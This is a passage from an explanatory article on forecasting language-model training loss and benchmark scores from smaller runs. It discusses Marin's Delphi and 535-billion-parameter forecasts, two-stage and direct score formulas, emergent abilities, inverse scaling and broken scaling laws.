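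The early measurements clearly helped, and early data helped on Delphi too. When Li and Liu gave TabPFN the first 20% of each of seven larger Delphi runs, its average error on the remainder fell by 56%. But the five measurements from the 535-billion-parameter run took a lot of compute to obtain. The last came 3.8% of the way through the run, and by then Marin had used about as much compute as it took to train its largest Delphi model.

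### Changing a run after forecasting it

Dial's chart of the training loss marks five changes during the run. Marin changed how it sent tokens to the experts, updated the data mix, and later moved to a second phase of data. It also extended the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Some of this was planned. Huxiu reported before most of the run was done that Marin had set aside about 20% of the tokens for a separate middle stage of training.

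Any of these changes can shift the loss independently of scale. Testing on Paloma avoids the problem with Snowball's training loss because the test text stays the same. A new data mix can still affect the result, since it may contain more or less text like Paloma's. A longer context can also lower the loss if the test passages are long enough for the model to use it.

Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the engineers would keep improving the model during the run, so the forecast would serve as a lower bound on performance. This is an upper bound on loss, since lower loss is better.

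A limit is a much weaker test than a forecast of the value itself. A final loss above the limit would show that Marin's forecast was too low, but a loss below it could mean either that the ladder was accurate and the changes helped, or that the ladder was wrong and the changes made up for the error. If the changes lowered the Paloma loss by 1%, for example, a forecast that was 1% too low would look exactly right. The final loss would also fall below the limit if the forecast was far too high.

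The limit isn't guaranteed either. Marin's run included agentic, coding and scientific data, and shifting towards such text late in training could make the model more useful but raise its loss on ordinary web pages.

Improving a model partway through an expensive run is sensible, and few developers would forgo it for a cleaner experiment. They can keep much of the test's value by publishing a new forecast before each change. They can also make the same change at the same point in the ladder runs, so that the fitted curve already includes its effect.

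Li and Liu's scoring covers only the first 14.6% of the run, so it doesn't show how close Marin's forecast came to the final Paloma loss. For now, the 535-billion-parameter run is better evidence that Marin can keep a very large run stable than that it can predict the loss to within 1%.

### Curves from other developers

In September 2026, Magic, a company that develops coding models, published *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which reports the losses of four models on text kept out of training. The models are labelled by compute, from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations. Their losses on private code were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. Magic drew a curve for these results and extended it beyond the largest run.

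The curve includes the largest run, so its closeness to that run is little evidence that Magic could have predicted it. The smaller runs alone can give a rough forecast. On a curve with an irreducible loss, each tenfold increase in compute brings a fixed fraction of the previous improvement. The first two improvements on private code were 0.024 and 0.020, a ratio of five sixths, so the next should have been about 0.017, giving a loss of 0.185. That is almost 5% below the 0.194 that Magic measured. For research papers, the same method gives 0.358, more than 6% below the measured 0.383.

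This check is rough because the compute labels may be rounded, and because a curve with three constants will pass exactly through any three suitable points, leaving no extra points to average out an unlucky run. Still, a forecaster with only the three smaller models could have drawn a smooth, convincing curve that was far too optimistic. The extended part of Magic's curve is a real forecast, which a future run with the same recipe could test.

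Magic also converts its losses into compute, and the result depends strongly on the test text. It estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, used 45 times as much compute as Magic's recipe would need to match the model's loss on research papers, and 127 times as much as it would need on mathematical reasoning.

Li and Liu tested forecasting methods on four large collections of past runs, a broader check than a single chosen success. In each collection, they used runs of smaller models to predict the final losses of larger ones. A conventional scaling-law formula had an average error between 0.02 and 0.03 on two collections of dense models, 0.06 on a collection of mixtures of experts, and 0.11 on a collection in which the training data varied from run to run. For a loss of about 3, these errors range from under 1% to almost 4%. TabPFN, which could account for more of the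 differences between runs, had an average error near 0.02 on all four.

These results fit Marin's record fairly well. Forecasts for dense models trained with one consistent recipe can have errors well under 1%, but the errors grow when the runs differ in ways the formula leaves out.

### Why the public record is probably too favourable

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, and they have little reason to publish the ones that turned out wrong. Huxiu points out that outsiders usually see only the finished model and its technical report, not the failed experiments. Marin, by contrast, states the aim and hypothesis of each experiment on GitHub beforehand and publishes the measurements as they come in, so it can't easily hide a bad result.

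Even an open project can choose which runs to forecast. Dial writes that a public forecast means something only if the team works on it and launches a design it trusts to scale predictably. For the 535-billion-parameter model, Marin preferred features it had already used in its two earlier mixtures of experts, and a new feature needed a larger advantage to make up for lacking that evidence of stability. This is careful engineering, but it means Marin has mostly forecast recipes selected for being predictable. A developer with a more experimental design should expect larger errors.

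The selection leaves out runs like an earlier one at Marin. Hall recalls that the team chose the settings for a 32-billion-parameter model without much testing and started training on whatever chips were available. Loss spikes then forced the team to change the architecture during the run, and it eventually moved the run to other hardware. The model turned out well, but no scaling law fitted beforehand could have accounted for those changes.

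Retrospective studies often remove such runs before they measure accuracy. Zhang and colleagues excluded runs that were unfinished or unstable, along with any whose final loss was above 4 or more than 0.3 worse than the best run with the same model size and amount of data. This was reasonable because a scaling law is meant to describe training that works. Li and Liu reused Zhang and colleagues' division of the data, so the same filter probably applies to part of their comparison. The errors in both studies therefore estimate how far off the loss forecast will be if a run goes well, but they leave out the chance that it will go badly, which a developer also has to consider before a launch.

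Marin's successes also aren't independent of each other, because one team made all the forecasts with related methods. Its runs are small by commercial standards. Even the 535-billion-parameter model used about 4 to 19 times less compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Evidence from the largest developers is scarce. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements to training that help little in small runs and much more in large ones, which could make a forecast from a ladder of small runs inaccurate. Davidson has to guess how AI companies measure such improvements, and he asks them to publish the data.

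## From loss to benchmark scores

Developers usually predict a benchmark score in two stages. They extrapolate a loss from the scaling ladder, then use a second fitted curve to convert that loss into a score.

### The two stages

Two-stage forecasts often use a loss other than the average over general text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, uses a task loss, which measures how well a model predicts the right answers to the test questions. In one question from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a woman has a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The model reads the question followed by the right ending, in which she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. The task loss on this question is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that ending, divided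 by the ending's length in bytes, so the wrong endings don't affect it.

In the first stage, the developer fits the Chinchilla law to the ladder's task losses and extends it to the target run. The second stage uses an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss. The floor, b, is roughly the score for guessing, and a + b is the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

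How much an error in predicted loss changes the predicted score depends on where the model is on this curve. Take a four-option test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 6 and L₀ = 0.8. If the developer predicts a loss of 0.85 and the target model's loss is 0.80, the forecast score is 57% and the actual score is 62.5%. At a loss of 1.4, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error changes the score by half a percentage point. Small models tend to be on the flat part, so it is also hard to estimate from their scores how steep the curve will become.

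Meta used this method in 2024 for its Llama 3 models, relating training compute to the probability of the correct answer, and that probability to accuracy. According to Bhagia and colleagues, Meta tested the forecast on only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

### Ai2's model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues tried the method on eight benchmarks. Their ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two of Ai2's OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets together. The smaller target took about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and the larger target about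 200 times as much.

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
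| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts for the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points. For the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The worst forecast was for ARC-Challenge, where scores rose from about 40% for the largest ladder model to 61.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The forecast was 51.5%, which accounted for only about half of that improvement.

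Both stages contributed to the errors. For ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the first stage predicted too high a loss and the second gave too low a score for any given loss, so the errors added up. For Social IQa, the first stage also predicted too high a loss, but the second gave too high a score, so the errors largely cancelled. The final forecast for the smaller target was only 1.2 points off, even though each stage alone had an error of more than 4%. A developer who checks only the final score can't tell whether both stages were accurate or their errors cancelled.

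Bhagia and colleagues suggest a way to identify, before the target run starts, which benchmarks will be hard to predict. They measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints (saved copies) of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, including two that they had left out of the main test, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second stage's error on the 7-billion-parameter model. Without Winogrande, which had the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error, the correlation falls to about 0.33. A fluctuating loss is a reason for caution, but these results are weak evidence for using it to rank benchmarks by predictability.

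Replacing the task loss with the loss on C4, a large collection of web text, also reduced the error on ARC-Challenge for the smaller target from 16.9% of the score to 1.4%. Averaged over all eight benchmarks and both targets, the error was 4.2% with the C4 loss and 6.0% with the task loss. The team still preferred the task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions than the others and so give less noisy scores. That is reasonable, but the team compared the options on the two target models themselves, so a developer who has to choose before seeing the result should expect somewhat larger errors.

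Forecasts also got worse when the ladder used less compute. The full ladder used 3.2% of the smaller target's compute, and its forecast came within 1.3% of the target's actual MMLU score. When the team cut the ladder to 0.1% of the target's compute, the error rose to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the same models for longer.

### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

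Marin also made two-stage forecasts for Delphi on MMLU, the programming problems in HumanEval and the math word problems in GSM8K. HumanEval and GSM8K are not multiple-choice, so Marin measured, in bits per byte, how well each model predicted a reference answer.

Delphi's small models could provide data for only the first stage. Below about 10²¹ operations, their scores stay near chance even though the probabilities they assign to the right answers improve steadily. A run 300 times smaller than the largest Delphi model uses about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so Marin's ladder was almost entirely on the flat part of the curve. Marin therefore fitted the sigmoid to a separate pool of models outside the ladder.

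This is a sensible workaround, but it assumes that a Delphi model and another developer's model will get the same score if they assign the same probability to the right answers. Delphi's 0.2% error in forecasting loss is not evidence for that assumption, because the loss forecast did not use a sigmoid.

### Why wrong answers matter

A multiple-choice score depends on more than the probability a model assigns to the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows how the relationship with compute weakens as that probability is converted into a score.

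A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, so even the right answer may get only a few percent. To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator keeps only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, and counts the model as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. The table shows how three models of increasing size do on one invented four-option question.

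| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Its natural logarithm | −4.6 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Probability of the other two combined | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Right answer's share of the four | 45% | 36% | 50% |
| Result | correct | wrong | correct |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, and a forecaster could easily extend the trend. But the medium model gets the question wrong because one wrong answer gained even more. With four options, the model is always correct if the right answer's share is above 50% and always wrong if it is below 25%. In between, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If the right answer has a share of 40%, the model gets the question right when the other three have 20% each and wrong when one of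 them has all 60%.

Both right and wrong answers tend to gain probability as models grow. For example, once a model has learned that the answer to a question is a river, it will give more probability to every river among the choices. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern on several benchmarks, but the probability of the wrong answers could differ by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one.

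They measured the effect on five model families and twelve benchmarks by calculating the correlation between score and training compute for each question. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that those of the listed options summed to one lowered that figure to about 40%. Scoring each answer as correct or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

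Part of that last drop is unavoidable. If a question goes from wrong to correct once as compute rises and never goes back, its rank correlation with compute can't exceed about 0.87. The correlation falls below 0.75 if the change comes among the smallest or largest quarter of the models. Such a question would look badly behaved by this measure even though its behaviour is very simple. The drop from 90% to 40% has no such explanation, because the shares vary continuously. For the same reason, a smoother score doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the shares, followed compute about as poorly as the shares themselves.

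Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't remove the effect. If probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only when one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so gains and losses needn't cancel. The average score can still rise smoothly if the proportion of questions with a strong wrong answer shrinks steadily as models grow, but a forecaster can't work out that curve from the right answers' probabilities alone.

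The obvious remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simple version of this, using a task loss that covers all the answer options. On some benchmarks it was more closely related to accuracy than the ordinary task loss, but it was harder to extrapolate from small models, and the prediction error on MMLU for the smaller target model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer of every question, but leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated.

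### Forecasting the score directly

A developer can also skip the loss and fit a curve to the scores themselves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, propose the formula

−log Q = A/Cᵅ

where C is compute, A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark, and Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. OpenAI had used a similar power law for GPT-4. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of the compute.

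Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ operations scores 47.5% on a four-option test, and one trained with 10²² scores 58.8%. After the correction for guessing, Q is 0.30 and 0.45, and −log Q is 1.20 and 0.80. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies −log Q by 0.66. Another factor of ten would bring −log Q to 0.53, which gives Q = 0.59 and a score of about 69%. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with two constants, while the two-stage method uses five for the loss and four for the sigmoid.

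Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs with 20 tokens per parameter and at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

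These extrapolations are short. In the example above, 6.7 times the compute raises the score by about 9 points, so an error of 2 points is more than a fifth of the change. The fit also excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. The method therefore can't forecast a benchmark on which every small model scores near chance, which is the situation Marin faced with Delphi.

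The formula wasn't clearly better than every alternative either. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a slightly higher average error (2.5 points) but a lower error on six of the twelve benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues also assume that a model with enough compute would get every question right. Because some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions, the researchers also provide a version of the formula with a lower maximum score.

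They extended the formula in two other ways. One version has separate terms for parameters and data, like the Chinchilla law, and had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs that were either larger or trained on far more tokens per parameter. The other predicts how often a model solves a programming problem given several attempts, and had an average error of 2.8 points on held-out runs.

#### Do two stages compound errors?

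Krajewski and colleagues also ran two-stage forecasts on their own models. The average error across the benchmarks was 4.7 points with a sigmoid and 4.4 with a straight line, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss, which carry over into the second stage and can grow there. Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two stages into one formula, the average error over all benchmarks and both targets rose from 6.0% to 7.0% of the score, and the fit failed on one benchmark.

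The experiments differ too much for either to settle the question. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated by factors of 80 and 200, to models trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter. They fitted the seven constants of their one-step formula to the final scores of 16 models, while the second stage of their two-step method could use about 1,400 checkpoints. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more finished models and extrapolated a short way at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

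Compounding may not fully explain Krajewski and colleagues' result. They write that two-stage models often matched the runs used for fitting better but extrapolated worse. In their averages, however, the two-stage models also had larger errors on the runs used for fitting, so part of the problem may be that these curves fit the data poorly. Two fitted curves in a row are just one longer formula from compute to score, so the number of constants, and whether the small runs can determine them, probably matters more than the number of stages.

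A developer whose small models already score well above chance can reasonably use the direct formula. If the small models still score at about chance, only a two-stage forecast has a trend to extrapolate.

### Predictable in 39% of cases

Krajewski and colleagues describe benchmark scores as predictable, but Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a simple trend in only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). Their paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reused results from Samir Gadre's team. On the other 28 tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, improved in a sudden jump, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

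Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "predictable". Lourie and colleagues required the score to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they counted an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Krajewski and colleagues' formula is itself S-shaped, so a task whose score rises from chance to a high level could fit it and still count as irregular under Lourie and colleagues' definition.

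The choice of tasks also matters. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks, trained on data that included code and mathematics, and excluded scores near chance. When they trained a second set of models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and only eight benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance. Those eight still fitted the formula well. The 46 tasks were much more varied and included some from BIG-Bench, a large collection of unusual tests.

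Both results can therefore be right. A developer with one consistent recipe and a benchmark that already shows progress has a good chance of predicting the score a short way ahead. If the developer picks a task without checking it first, the chance of finding a simple trend is probably less than even. But different definitions can't explain the tasks on which larger models do worse. Krajewski and colleagues' formula would fail on those tasks too, because the scores it predicts can only rise with compute.

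Whether a task's scores are predictable also depends on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and another project had both used, and found that three behaved differently in the two sets of results. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set but improved steadily in the other, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one project but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

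Gadre's team found that the average error over 17 tasks followed the loss closely, even though the error on many individual tasks did not. A developer can use an average to predict whether a new model will be better overall, but not whether it will pass a particular test.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Several studies have found that models trained on the same data tend to get similar benchmark scores when they have the same loss, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or with more tokens. Two-stage forecasts rely on this regularity, which means a small model trained for a long time can help predict the score of a large one.

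The regularity can fail when the training data changes. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured loss on samples from 100 programming languages, the groups followed different curves, and models trained on C4 seemed to reach much better scores despite a worse loss.

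Both comparisons used the same models and HellaSwag scores, and differed only in the text used to measure the loss. RedPajama contains source code, while C4 is web text, so training on RedPajama probably lowers the loss on code without making a model any better at choosing the ending of an everyday story. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better when the loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when the loss was measured on code.

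A loss is an average over a particular text, so two models can have the same loss but be good at different parts of the text. Models trained on the same data usually improve on those parts in much the same order, but models trained on different data may not. A developer who changes the data mixture between the ladder and the target run therefore risks mispredicting benchmark scores from loss, even if the loss forecast is exactly right.

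### Choosing between datasets and runs

Developers comparing two datasets often need to know only which is better, not the exact scores. Ian Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide, a public suite of small models trained on 25 datasets, to study how well small experiments predict which dataset will work best for a larger model.

DataDecide's records also provided the training data for NeuNeu, a forecasting method from Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. NeuNeu is a small neural network that replaces the fitted formula. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 runs, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 curves.

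NeuNeu forecasts a run's benchmark scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. The usual loss would compress these probabilities into one average. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs that were not in its training data, using the first 20% of each run to predict the scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a sigmoid that converts loss into accuracy, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true future loss instead of a forecast.

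About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the sigmoid with a network that used the run's own scores, and only about 10% from the individual token probabilities. The early scores weren't enough by themselves, since an existing network for extending learning curves of all kinds also used them and did only about as well as the sigmoid. NeuNeu had the advantage of training on thousands of language-model curves.

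NeuNeu also worked on some models unlike those it had learned from, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a standard transformer. On 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues withheld from its training, its error was lower than that of sigmoids fitted to the same tasks. It also gives a range for each forecast. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%.

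The developer has to start the target run before NeuNeu can make a forecast, as with extrapolating a run's own loss curve, so the forecast comes too late to help choose the recipe. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, so its accuracy on code or long written solutions is unknown.

They then checked how often each method could pick the better of two runs from the first 20% of training. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the sigmoid 63.7%, while guessing would give 50%. A forecast with a small average error can therefore still pick the wrong run in almost a quarter of comparisons. When two runs end within a point of each other, an error of 2 points can reverse their order. The pairs could differ in model size or design as well as in data, so these figures don't measure exactly how often a small run identifies the better dataset.

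Another approach keeps the simple fitted curve but measures the model on more relevant text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) computes its measures from the probabilities a model gives to each next token in expert-written solutions to reasoning problems. On average, the best measure's ranking of models from different families had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. The measures also followed smooth power laws during training, so developers can extrapolate them from early checkpoints. However, they measure how well a model predicts someone else's solution, which it may be able to do before it can find its own.

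## Abilities that appear suddenly or get worse with scale

On some tasks, every model on the ladder scores zero or no better than chance, and then a larger model does well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, a forecaster can't predict an emergent ability by extending the smaller models' scores.

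"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations, so the scale at which an ability appears depends on the model's design and training as well as the task.

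When scores stay flat as models grow, developers can also blame the wrong cause. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with the same general design but about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance.

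### Does the scoring create the jump?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. The model then succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

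| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance of no successes on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% | almost zero |

As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the average number of correct steps rises only from six to nine, but the score rises from 0.6% to 35%. A short test makes the jump look sharper, because weaker models often score exactly zero.

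Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved gradually with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two strict measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That share would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those measures anyway. But the team also produced sudden "abilities" in small image networks by choosing a strict measure, so scoring alone can make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

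The strict score can still matter when the underlying progress is smooth, because a program with one wrong line may not run, and a user may care only whether it does. Smooth progress also doesn't necessarily make the strict score predictable. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the right answers improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

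### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that strict scoring doesn't explain. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training on twelve benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. These four were MMLU (English exam questions), C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), and the GSM8K math problems in both languages.

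Training a series of small models would not have revealed this change in advance. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with at most 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better), and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve it without learning any answers, just by spreading its probabilities more evenly. If the right answers are evenly spread across four options, a model that always puts 70% on the same option and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02, while a model that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75. Before the threshold, none of the models did better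 than 0.75. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had relied on the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappear under smoother scoring, so part of the progress they saw may not have come from learning answers.

Once a developer knows the threshold, a loss forecast can show whether the target run will cross it. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it. The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Du and colleagues also didn't try smoother measures on the math problems.

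*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests why some jumps are real, using simpler tasks such as copying a string. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned a pattern of attention that the task depends on. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. When the researchers copied the pattern into an earlier checkpoint, the ability appeared there too.

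The abilities appeared at different times depending on the random starting parameters, and larger models acquired them earlier and in more of the runs. For abilities like these, a forecaster could at best give the probability that a run of a given size will have the ability by a given step, and a developer who trains the target model only once could get either outcome.

### Scores that get worse before they get better

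On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. If scores fall and then recover as models grow, the scaling is U-shaped. Lourie and colleagues point out that you can't use small models' results to predict scores after such a turn, because the formula that fits the first part of the curve doesn't apply to the rest.

The best-known example is hindsight neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest. The model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision. For example, a man has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses $89.50 on average, so taking it was a mistake despite the result. But in the worked examples before the question, every good bet pays off and every bad one loses, so a model can get them all right by looking only at the result.

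This could explain a U-shape. A weak model guesses and scores about 50%. A better one picks up the misleading shortcut and scores less than 50%, and a still better one works out the average gain and gets the questions right. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, accuracy fell as the company's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall. GPT-4 also differed from those models in its training data, so size may not fully explain the improvement.

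The effect of a training method can also reverse with scale. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who tested the method on a series of small models would have dropped it. Another team soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, so the reversal wasn't a fixed property of the method.

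### Measuring very low success rates

The simplest way to anticipate a jump is to measure small models more precisely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem up to 100,000 times, stopping after one or two successes. If the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%. The model would almost certainly score zero on that problem in an ordinary test.

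The researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted a curve to these success rates. Before training the largest model, they predicted its score on code generation to within 0.05%. The extrapolation was short, since the largest run used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the one before it. On some other tasks, success rates rose faster than the curve's formula allows, so its forecasts would have been too low.

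The method needs an automatic way to check answers. It doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which hides a real success rate of 0.005%.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Fine-tuning a small model on a task can bring out an ability that the model doesn't show when given only a few examples in its prompt. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when larger models would do the task from the prompt alone. They fine-tuned each of several checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of task data and, for each amount, found the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise. With less data, the rise came later, at a lower loss. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

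They tested the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the method needed checkpoints trained with about half the compute at which the ability appeared. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with checkpoints at about a quarter of that level. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score extrapolated over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but it started from models that could already solve some of the problems.

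The standard for success was also fairly loose. A forecast counted as successful if it predicted the loss at which scores start to rise to within 0.1. Near 5 × 10²² operations, where MMLU scores began to rise, Hoffmann's constants imply that a 0.1 difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 5- to 10-fold difference in compute. A successful forecast could therefore be off by more than the fourfold lead it was supposed to provide. The conversion from loss to compute is rough because the models used different data, and forecasts that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were well within the limit.

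Snell and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA 2, Meta's family of models, would start to improve on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast, and even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of the problems. They caution that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents. Many of the dangerous abilities that developers want to anticipate are probably of this kind.

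### Curves with a bend

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows the trend to change. With one break, it is

y = a + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, x is the model size, compute or amount of data, and a is the limit that y approaches as x grows. On logarithmic axes, y − a falls with slope c₀ well before the break at d and with slope c₀ + c₁ well after it. The constant f sets how gradually the slope changes. With more breaks, the formula can also describe double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again.

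Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler ones on a public collection of scaling results. The formula extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Krajewski and colleagues later found less of an advantage when they used a one-break version to predict benchmark scores.

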